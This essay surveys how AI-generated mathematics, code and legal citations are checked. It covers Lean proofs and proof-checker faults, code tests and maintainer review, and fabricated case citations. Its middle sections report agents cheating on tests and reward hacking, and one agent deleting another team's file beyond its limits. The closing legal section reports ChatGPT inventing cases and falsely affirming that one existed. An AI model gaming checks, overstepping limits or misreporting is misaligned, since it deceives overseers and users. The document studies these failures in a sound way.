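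Lean had already checked the logic, so the readers were mainly working out why the theorem is true and which earlier ideas the proof uses. Without Lean, they would also have had to check for subtle mistakes. In 2019 Aaronson blogged about an earlier attempt to prove the conjecture, and that attempt turned out to be wrong.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had read it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean. There was no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

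The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It is the conjecture that every point where the function equals zero lies on one particular line, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

Eight days before the release Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean's users and developers answered all four for Alpöge's proof within a day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

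1. Does the formal statement match the informal one? The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts had vetted it. In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½.
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process it without errors? Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same file.
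3. Does the code prove that statement? Somebody could in principle have redefined a term to make the theorem trivial. Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file containing only Mathlib's version, and found that they were the same.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

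Andrew Sutherland of MIT published the results of each run in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof uses only the three standard axioms. One independent checker, nanoda, took 28 minutes to check the proof, and another, con-leche, took just over three. Anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the checks. A third checker, lean4lean, reached its usual step limit on five of the 175,187 files, but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

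On the same day, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general version of the hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Torres notes, Vakil added that several people had found problems in it using AI models. Anyone who trusted human proofs and distrusted AI ones would have favoured the weaker proof.

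### When mathematicians check the ideas themselves

On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time is at most proportional to the size of the network. Whether such an algorithm exists had been an open question for decades. According to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (the model GPT-6.2 Astra) and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

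Checking a single tree that the algorithm produces is easy. Suppose linking towns A and B costs 1, linking B and C costs 2, and linking A and C costs 3. The algorithm chooses the first two links and omits the third. The tree's route from A to C goes through B. Neither link on that route costs more than 3, so swapping in the omitted link would save nothing. A tree is the cheapest possible if every omitted link passes this test.

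The researchers made a much broader claim, that the algorithm quickly finds the cheapest tree for every network. Testing even a million networks can't establish this, so somebody has to check the argument. Khanna, Putterman and Song did so by working through it themselves. Simplifying it also helped, because mistakes are easier to spot in a shorter argument and more people will read it.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models, fewer than half of them with Lean code. Buzzard notes on Xena that by mid-November OpenAI had retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. Few people had yet read most of the papers carefully, so the small number of retractions is weak evidence about the error rate.

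### Does the formal statement mean what people think?

The kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, so someone still has to confirm that the statement is the intended one. Buzzard illustrates this specification gap with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are natural numbers and n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

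Someone would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it. About 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code have a simple form of this problem, because the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, though a reader who saw that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it did.

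Even careful authors can overstate what they have proved. *The Footprint Moved* reports the website Artificial Wasteland's review of 26 of its own Lean files. Six checkers accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved.

The main tool against this problem is Comparator, one of the two used on the Riemann proof. Someone writes the intended statement in a separate file, and Comparator confirms that the code proves exactly that. It cannot check whether the separate file is right, so a person has to read it closely. Alpöge's release also proved theorems about relatives of the zeta function, and Alpöge had to write new statements for them. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains that in two of these statements, changing "greater than 0" to "at least 0" would have let in genuine zeros that the theorem must exclude.

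Some statements are also very long. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions that matter, and thought the best evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom's system had proved it. His reasoning was presumably that a mistaken definition would probably have made the classification false, and so impossible to prove. The proof is good evidence against many mistakes, but not against one that makes the theorem weaker.

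A correct statement with a valid Lean proof can still have a faulty written proof. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions to certain equations of fluid flow can become infinite, and shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof may still establish the theorem, but it gives a reader no reason to trust the written argument.

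They also prove that translating mathematical text faithfully into Lean is, in general, even harder than the halting problem. As with the earlier undecidability results, an expert can still compare one theorem with its formal statement. But readers who want to learn from a written proof can't rely on the Lean code to reveal mistakes in the written version.

### Extra axioms and faulty checkers

A false axiom makes it possible to prove anything, as the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Lean can work out a calculation by its own logical rules, or it can run compiled code, which is faster but adds an axiom that the compiled result is correct. Trail of Bits used both methods to extract one character from a position far past the end of a short text. Lean's rules gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the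 whole text. Together, these results "proved" that an empty text and a non-empty one were equal, and Fermat's Last Theorem followed from the contradiction in a few lines.

The trick showed up in the printed list of axioms, which contained a fourth entry beside the standard three. In a discussion among Lean users, Jason Rute (2025) said that every added axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". But a change in the list isn't always a bad sign. When Artificial Wasteland updated Lean, an extra axiom appeared in the lists for eight theorems, although nobody had changed the files. It was one of the standard three, and the theorems meant the same as before.

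The kernel can also have faults. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean's kernel accepted it. The kernel had failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. As de Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), a week-old version of nanoda also accepted the disproof, because of an unrelated mistake that its developer had already fixed. Lean's developers released a fix for the kernel one hour after someone reported the fault.

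In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who helped to develop another proof checker, Isabelle, concludes from the episode that Lean's kernel contains too much. Some other systems start from a few basic rules and build the complicated features outside the kernel, where a mistake can't produce a false theorem. Paulson also doubts the value of extra checkers, because Paulson knows of no case where one caught a false proof that the main kernel had accepted.

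According to de Moura's account of the incident, a security-focused AI system from OpenAI later found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda, the second checker, caught all of them. So the second checker does help, as second checks usually do when their mistakes are independent of the first one's. But somebody could still search for a proof that exploits a fault in each checker.

Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, supervised Claude as it wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) explains that the proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker. A fault in the software that turns con-leche into a working program could still make it accept a false theorem, so Breitner used AI to make a second version in another language, Rust. The two languages' software is very unlikely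 to have the same fault.

Yampolskiy's regress argument, that every checker needs another checker, applies almost literally here. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and that proof also assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, contains no contradiction. But a false theorem would get through because of the kernel only if the kernel had accepted a faulty proof about con-leche, con-leche contained an actual mistake, and the theorem exploited that mistake. The theorem would also have to pass every other checker that people ran. General doubt about verification doesn't make this combination any more likely.

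Faults in checkers matter more now because AI models are good at finding them. Some people worry that a model told to prove a theorem might exploit a fault instead of finding a valid proof. *Riemann con leche* (December 2026) reports that Breitner had not seen this happen unless someone asked for it. Users can still guard against it by running several up-to-date checkers, which a single Lean command now does.

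### From a theorem to a decision about encryption

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of newer encryption methods meant to resist quantum computers. According to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), an internal Claude model found the results, and Lean has checked the proofs. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

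The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Organisations that use ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US cryptographic standards based on lattices, needed to know whether the standards were still safe.

The theorem doesn't settle that, partly because it describes how the running time grows, not how long an attack takes on a key of a particular size. Suppose, as an invented example, that an old attack on a problem of size n takes 2^(n/10) steps and a new one takes n^(log₂ n). At n = 4,096 the new attack takes 2¹⁴⁴ steps instead of about 2⁴¹⁰. At n = 1,024 it takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of about 2¹⁰², which is still far too many to be practical. A user also needs to know whether the standards rely on the type of problem the theorem covers, and how soon anyone could build a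 large enough quantum computer.

These questions went to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers that assesses reports of broken encryption. The panel found in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. It expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to keep moving to encryption that resists quantum computers. NIST, which issues the two standards, said on 3 December that it remained confident in them.

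Lean cannot check the panel's expectation that the attack will improve, because that is a forecast. Someone can therefore be almost certain of the theorem and much less certain of the advice. The panel would have faced the same difficulty if a person had discovered the attack.

### Can people know a theorem whose proof nobody has read?

Philosophers were arguing about proofs that nobody had read in full long before AI systems wrote any. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring regions must differ in colour. Their computer worked through well over a thousand cases, in far more detail than anyone could check by hand.

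Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem gave mathematicians a new kind of mathematical knowledge. A mathematician can survey a traditional proof, which means going through it and seeing that the conclusion follows. Nobody could survey the computer's part of the four-colour proof, so people had to rely on evidence that the machine and its program had worked properly. Tymoczko concluded that their knowledge of the theorem was partly empirical, like knowledge of an experiment's result. He imagined Martian mathematicians who accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof because a brilliant colleague, Simon, has always been right. Relying on a computer seemed to him to have the same form, although people have better reasons to trust computers.

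Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that being able to survey a proof matters for checking it, but isn't part of what makes it a proof. On this view, Appel and Haken checked their proof in a new way but left the concept of proof unchanged. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied the same year that long hand calculations already depend on empirical trust in whoever does them. Tyler Burge argued in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998) that relying on a computer need not make the resulting knowledge empirical, any more than relying on memory does.

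Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005, using a checker called Coq. People could now trust a general checker that had been used on many other proofs, instead of a program that Appel and Haken had written for one problem. But they still could not survey the proof, so this did not fully answer Tymoczko's objection.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, has a similar doubt about recent AI results. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Friedman believes claims that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Methodological skepticism, as Friedman terms it, holds that people know a theorem only once they have studied the proof and convinced themselves.

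By that standard, mathematicians also don't know the many theorems they accept from colleagues without reading the proofs. Human review is also not always conclusive. When Hales submitted the original proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998, a team of referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led the effort to produce the formal proof, which took 20 work-years.

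Readers can learn why a theorem is true by studying its proof, but not from a Lean certificate. OpenAI's October results included a proof, with a Lean certificate, of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked towards a proof for many years, began reading the written version that night and found much of it unclear, as her husband Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The Mathocalypse*. She had strong evidence that the conjecture was true, but did not yet understand why.

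## Software

A proof checker can also check a proof about a program, such as a proof that the program sorts every list correctly. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that no such proof can guarantee what a computer will do, and that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". People can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is a physical process, and the machine may overheat or have a faulty chip.

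In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely reported that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to some divisions. A proof that a program divides correctly would not have ruled out these errors, because it would have relied on the assumption that the processor worked as Intel described.

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had attacked program verification on different grounds in 1979. They thought mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another and use the result. They argued that nobody would do this for a long, dull proof about a payroll program. They also predicted that a real program would never pass an automatic verifier, because every large program contains mistakes.

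A programmer with ten years' experience of statistical software agreed with them in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979) and could not recall any case where a proof would have been useful. The letter also distinguishes bugs in a program from errors in its specification, and a proof rules out only the bugs.

Ten computer scientists replied to Fetzer in an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, denying that program verification was meant to provide an absolute guarantee. This is the high-standards objection again. The generality objection also applies, since Fetzer's argument works equally well against a pocket calculator. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, pointed out that Alan Turing and John von Neumann had each proved a small program correct in the 1940s. But those proofs concerned the programs' logic, and Fetzer agreed that people can prove things about that.

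Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, refutes in a few lines the claim that verification is always impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and some specifications are so weak that every program meets them. Proving that a program meets such a specification takes one step, even for a program on a real machine. That proof has no practical use, though, and Fetzer is right that a proof for a useful specification, such as "the machine prints the right total", has to assume something about the hardware.

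A test needs no such assumption, because it runs the program on the machine itself. But it covers only the inputs that somebody tries.

### What CompCert and seL4 showed

Two later projects tested these arguments. Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed CompCert, a compiler that translates programs in the language C into processor instructions, and used the proof checker Coq to prove that the instructions do what the C code prescribes. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported that they had tested a range of compilers on randomly generated programs and found more than 325 new bugs. They also found mistakes in CompCert, but only in parts that the proof did not cover. In six years of processor time, they found no wrong translations by the verified part.

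seL4 is the core of an operating system, the part that controls which memory and devices other programs can use. Gerwin Klein and colleagues finished a proof in 2009 that its roughly 8,700 lines of C meet their specification.

The prediction that no real program would ever pass a verifier was wrong. Software checked the proofs, so they did not need a crowd of interested readers. But neither project refuted Fetzer. The seL4 proof assumed that the hardware worked and, at first, that the compiler was correct. In 2018 researchers announced Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let programs read memory they were not supposed to access, and seL4's developers had to add a defence for the affected chips.

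The proof for seL4 took about 20 person-years, or one person-year for every 435 lines of code. At that rate, ten million lines would take about 23,000 person-years, so most programmers have relied on tests and on reading one another's code.

### Three ways to check a sorting function

Suppose a user asks a model for a function that sorts a list of numbers in increasing order. The model's function puts the numbers in a set, which stores each value only once, and then sorts the set. Given 3, 1, 3, 2, it returns 1, 2, 3 and loses one of the 3s.

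A test runs the function on chosen inputs and checks the results. Once written, it runs in a fraction of a second and will catch a function that crashes or leaves the list in the wrong order. But if the test only checks that no number is smaller than the one before it, this function will pass on every list. A better test compares the output with the right answer, but it catches the error only if the list contains a duplicate. About 1% of lists of five random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 contain a duplicate, so there is a 37% chance that none of 100 such lists will contain one.

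In human review, another programmer reads the code. Anyone who knows what a set does could spot this mistake without running anything. A reviewer can also notice problems that tests rarely cover, such as code that will be hard to change later. Review takes a skilled person's time, and a reviewer who skims that line will miss the mistake.

Formal verification proves that the output meets a specification for every possible input. Somebody has to write the specification first, and "the output is in order" is too weak, since even an empty list meets it. The table shows three possible outputs for the input 3, 1, 3, 2:

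| Output | In order | Same length as input | Same values as input | Each value appears as often as in input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 1, 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1, 2, 3, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second output is wrong, although it has the right length and contains the right values. The fuller specification therefore requires the output to be in order and to contain each value exactly as often as the input does.

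The model's function does not meet this specification, so no valid proof could show that it does. Another function does meet it. It looks for two neighbouring numbers in the wrong order, swaps them, and repeats until there are none left. The proof has three parts:

1. A swap moves numbers but never adds or removes any, so each value always appears as often as it did in the input.
2. The function stops only when no two neighbours are in the wrong order, and then the whole list is in order.
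3. Each swap reduces the number of pairs in the wrong order by exactly one, counting pairs that are not neighbours, so the function must stop.

The list 3, 1, 3, 2 has three pairs in the wrong order, and the function makes three swaps, giving 1, 3, 3, 2, then 1, 3, 2, 3, then 1, 2, 3, 3. Rice's theorem does not rule out the proof, because the proof concerns one program rather than all of them.

The specification still sets no time limit, and this function could need about 500 billion swaps to sort a million numbers. It may also differ from what the user wanted. Someone sorting customer numbers for a mailing may want each customer to appear once, in which case the model's first function was right and the fuller specification is wrong.

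### How often maintainers reject code that passes its tests

On a shared software project, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main code. Benchmarks usually replace the maintainers with tests. SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains 500 real issues from open-source projects, and a model counts as solving one if its change passes that issue's tests.

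Several studies have compared whether AI-written code passes tests with whether it is ready to merge. METR's *Research Update* (2025), from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large software projects. The model passed the hidden tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests, four of which had passed. None was ready to merge. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, most had poor documentation or formatting, and one did not properly do what the task required. The staff estimated that the four would take 26 minutes each to fix, compared with the average of 1.3 hours that the original programmers had spent on the tasks.

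Four pull requests is a small sample, and METR's staff were not the maintainers. For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 pull requests from five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score when scaling the models' results. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

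Some of those rejections were for bugs, but many were for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer normally gets comments and can revise the code. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figure of one half probably doesn't describe current models.

If "wrong" means only that the code misbehaves, the share is much smaller. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8% of the changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests were incorrect. Someone who needs a script to run once can rely on a figure like that, but a maintainer who will have to maintain the code for ten years should give more weight to METR's.

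Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a benchmark meant to capture the maintainers' standard. Maintainers of 36 projects helped write the tasks and the criteria for merging, and a change that fails an essential criterion scores zero. In one task, the model has to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The screen output is the same, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line will go there.

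Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 50 hardest tasks, 13.4%. Models have improved since. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version, reports scores of 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in which benchmarks people use.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI explains that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so the tests may fail a different solution that works just as well. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) shows how this affects error measurements. It re-examined 60 changes that passed the official tests but failed a stricter set, and 30 that passed both. It concluded that eight of the 60 were correct and had failed mostly because the stricter tests demanded details that the issue never mentioned, such as the exact text of a message. It also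 found errors in three of the 30, each on an input that no test had tried.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a way to find tests that are too strict. The researchers relax a suspect test and rerun it on code changes that failed the original version. The relaxed test counts only if it still fails on the unrepaired code and still passes every solution that passed before.

### Why the remaining errors fit the check

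Suppose a model gets a task right on 50% of its attempts, makes a mistake that the tests catch on 40%, and makes one that they miss on 10%. If it keeps trying until the tests pass, one in six of its final answers will be wrong (10 ÷ 60). On a harder task, it might get 5% of attempts right, while the tests catch a mistake on 85% and miss one on 10%. Then two in three of its final answers will be wrong (10 ÷ 15), even though the tests now catch 89% of the wrong attempts instead of 80%.

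In this example, repeated attempts filter out the errors that the tests catch and leave the others, even though the model isn't trying to fool anyone.

Training can strengthen the effect. In reinforcement learning for software, developers often reward a model when its program passes tests. A wrong program that passes earns the same reward as a correct one, so training encourages both. A false acceptance rate measured on an older model's mistakes may therefore be far too low for a model trained against similar tests. METR warned in its 2025 update that pursuing higher automatic scores may worsen "reward hacking", in which a model gets a good score without doing the job.

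Instructions also affect whether agents cheat on tests. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions stated that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. The rate was 94% among agents who then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, and 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. So if one agent in a team cheats on a test, its teammates' passing results are weak evidence that their code works.

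How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this share ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

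The tracker helps a company choose between the two models and decide how closely to watch each one, which the statement "AI agents cheat" cannot do because it is true of both. The tracker's percentages are not error rates for code, because Gray Swan also counts an agent as cheating if it oversteps its limits. One agent, for example, freed up storage space by deleting a large file that another team was still using. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of these scenarios may also cheat more often under instructions like Vaid's.

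Test designers can respond by making the check harder to anticipate. METR hid its tests from the model, and Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private. Before Lu and colleagues use a FrontierCode task, its author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong solution, and tightens the criteria if that works. The benchmark gives zero to any run in which the model looked up the solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, searches the records of its past evaluations for cheating.

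A human programmer who gets a bonus for passing tests faces a similar temptation. But a model can make far more attempts, and its developers may have trained it on thousands of such tests.

### What happens to review when output doubles

Human review avoids the weaknesses of tests, but people can only read so much. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests were labelled as written by AI.

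The number of reviewers grew much more slowly, so each had about twice as many pull requests to deal with. The company mostly coped by using AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If these shares apply to the monthly averages, people commented on about eight of each developer's pull requests per month before and about nine after, while the number without a human comment rose from about 13 to about 35. People were doing roughly as much careful review as before, but it covered a much smaller fraction of the code.

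Open-source projects show a similar pattern where automation is heaviest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects on GitHub. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and this rate held steady. For contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

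The code at He and colleagues' company did not appear to get worse. Programmers can revert, or undo, a merged change that causes trouble, and the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If AI-written changes had often broken the company's product, people would have noticed quickly and undone them. But people revert a faulty change only if somebody notices the fault. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty and people notice 40% of the faults, so they revert 20 changes, or 2%. If the number of faulty changes doubles to 100 but people notice only 20% of the faults, they again revert 20. The revert rate stays at 2%, while the faults left in the code rise from 30 to 80.

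Nothing in the study shows that this happened, but it's a real possibility because people read less of the code. Counting reverts also misses faults that take a long time to appear, such as a security hole nobody has exploited yet, and faults that programmers repair without undoing the change. And if the revert rate stays constant while the number of changes doubles, the number of reverts doubles too. He and colleagues are careful to conclude only that they found no sudden drop in quality.

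A thorough audit of 200 randomly chosen changes, like the librarian's audit of citations, would give the company a better estimate of the faults that nobody had noticed.

### AI-written code that comes with a proof

Formal verification has been rare because it takes so much work, but it may take less if AI can write proofs as well as programs. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that the programs met them. Models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language with a built-in prover, 44% in Verus, a similar tool for Rust, and 27% in Lean. On an older set of Dafny problems, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

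That benchmark gave the models the specifications. Most users have only a description in ordinary words, so the model has to write the specification too, and a successful proof can then mean very little. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, had Claude Opus 4.7 solve 164 short programming problems ten times each, using another team's method for producing Dafny code. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no statement of what the result should be. For these programs, Dafny had checked things such as whether they would eventually stop, but not whether their answers were right.

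Ladkin's one-step proof is a joke about a specification that every program meets. Nearly 95% of the "verified" programs here were close to that case, because their specifications did not constrain the answer. The 99.1% figure is accurate about the verifier, but a company that advertised it would mislead anyone who took it for the share of programs that were correct.

Vempaty and colleagues' system requires each proof to refer to a separate specification, which helps, but the specification can still be too weak. They give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only that the result be at least zero. A function that always returns 0 would meet it. When they ran the system's verified Rust programs on hidden tests, 11.5% failed on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. The tests may contain some mistakes, but most of these failures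 probably come from specifications that did not capture the problem.

Tests can catch errors that a proof misses when they come from somebody other than the model that wrote the specification. A test the model derived from its own specification would probably repeat any misunderstanding in it.

Producing a specification, program and proof from an ordinary description is still much harder than meeting a given specification. On VeriContest, a benchmark of programming-contest problems in Rust, Vempaty and colleagues' system completed the whole task in 7.8% of its attempts, compared with 5.5% for GPT-5.5, the previous best. Newer models may do much better. Claude has since produced 17 million lines of Lean for the Riemann hypothesis, so finding proofs is unlikely to remain the main difficulty for ordinary programs. Getting the specification right could remain difficult for longer.

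VeriContest checks for this problem by turning the specification into a small program and running it on answers already known to be right or wrong. For the sorting function, someone could supply the input 3, 1, 3, 2 with the wrong answer 1, 2, 3. A specification that only requires increasing order would accept that answer, which would show that the specification is too weak. But this test depends on someone thinking to include a list with a duplicate.

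## Legal citations

Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look up citations, so a false one is more likely to be discovered quickly than a software bug, which can go unnoticed for years. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first well-known case of lawyers filing citations that a chatbot had made up, the opposing lawyers discovered the problem when they looked up the citations.

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty that sets a two-year limit. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted cases in which a bankruptcy had paused that limit. His firm's database gave him little access to federal cases, so he asked ChatGPT, which he thought was a "super search engine". It produced cases that did not exist. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing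 without reading any of the cases it cited.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they had found did not support Mata's argument. The court could not find the missing cases either, and ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They handed in excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Schwartz had already searched for one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, without finding it, but he testified that he never thought ChatGPT could make up a case.

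Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial legal databases. He first implied to the court that this answer had misled him, and later said that it had confirmed his suspicions. Asking the court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* was a better check. Its clerk confirmed that the decision was not authentic and that nobody called Varghese had been a party there since electronic filing began in 2010.

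ChatGPT had invented six of the decisions. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them and to write to Mata and every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion.

### How many cases courts have recorded

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of similar cases. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database mostly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, and it leaves out mere allegations. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. The total had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

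The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin's database lists 462 from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the first eight weeks of the fourth, a pace of about 200 a quarter. He mainly credits better AI models and tools. But some of the fall may disappear as he finds more decisions. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. The database held only 712 cases at the end of 2025, so he added at least 232 of the earlier ones after that.

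These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-generated citations or how many false ones escaped notice. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

About two-thirds of the cases come from the United States (1,492 of 2,184 on 10 October; Vaquill AI, 2026), partly because American court records are easier to search. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases that month. Most of the people in Charlotin's database represented themselves, but more than 800 cases involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

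Some penalties are now much heavier than the one in *Mata*. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that a court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 of the other side's fees and recommended that the Alabama State Bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise. In Massachusetts, a federal judge removed a California lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay costs of up to $10,000 (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*).

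Lawyers' conduct after the error is found also matters. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent American cases involving lawyers. Serious consequences were much less common when lawyers promptly admitted the mistake, and more common when they gave misleading explanations or blamed someone else. Castel likewise wrote that the record would "look quite different" if Mata's lawyers had owned up early.

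### Four questions about one citation

Some of the cases cited in the invented *Varghese* opinion were real, including *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, 525 U.S. 155 (1999), which the opinion quoted on the purpose of the Montreal Convention. A lawyer who wanted to use that citation would need to find out four things.

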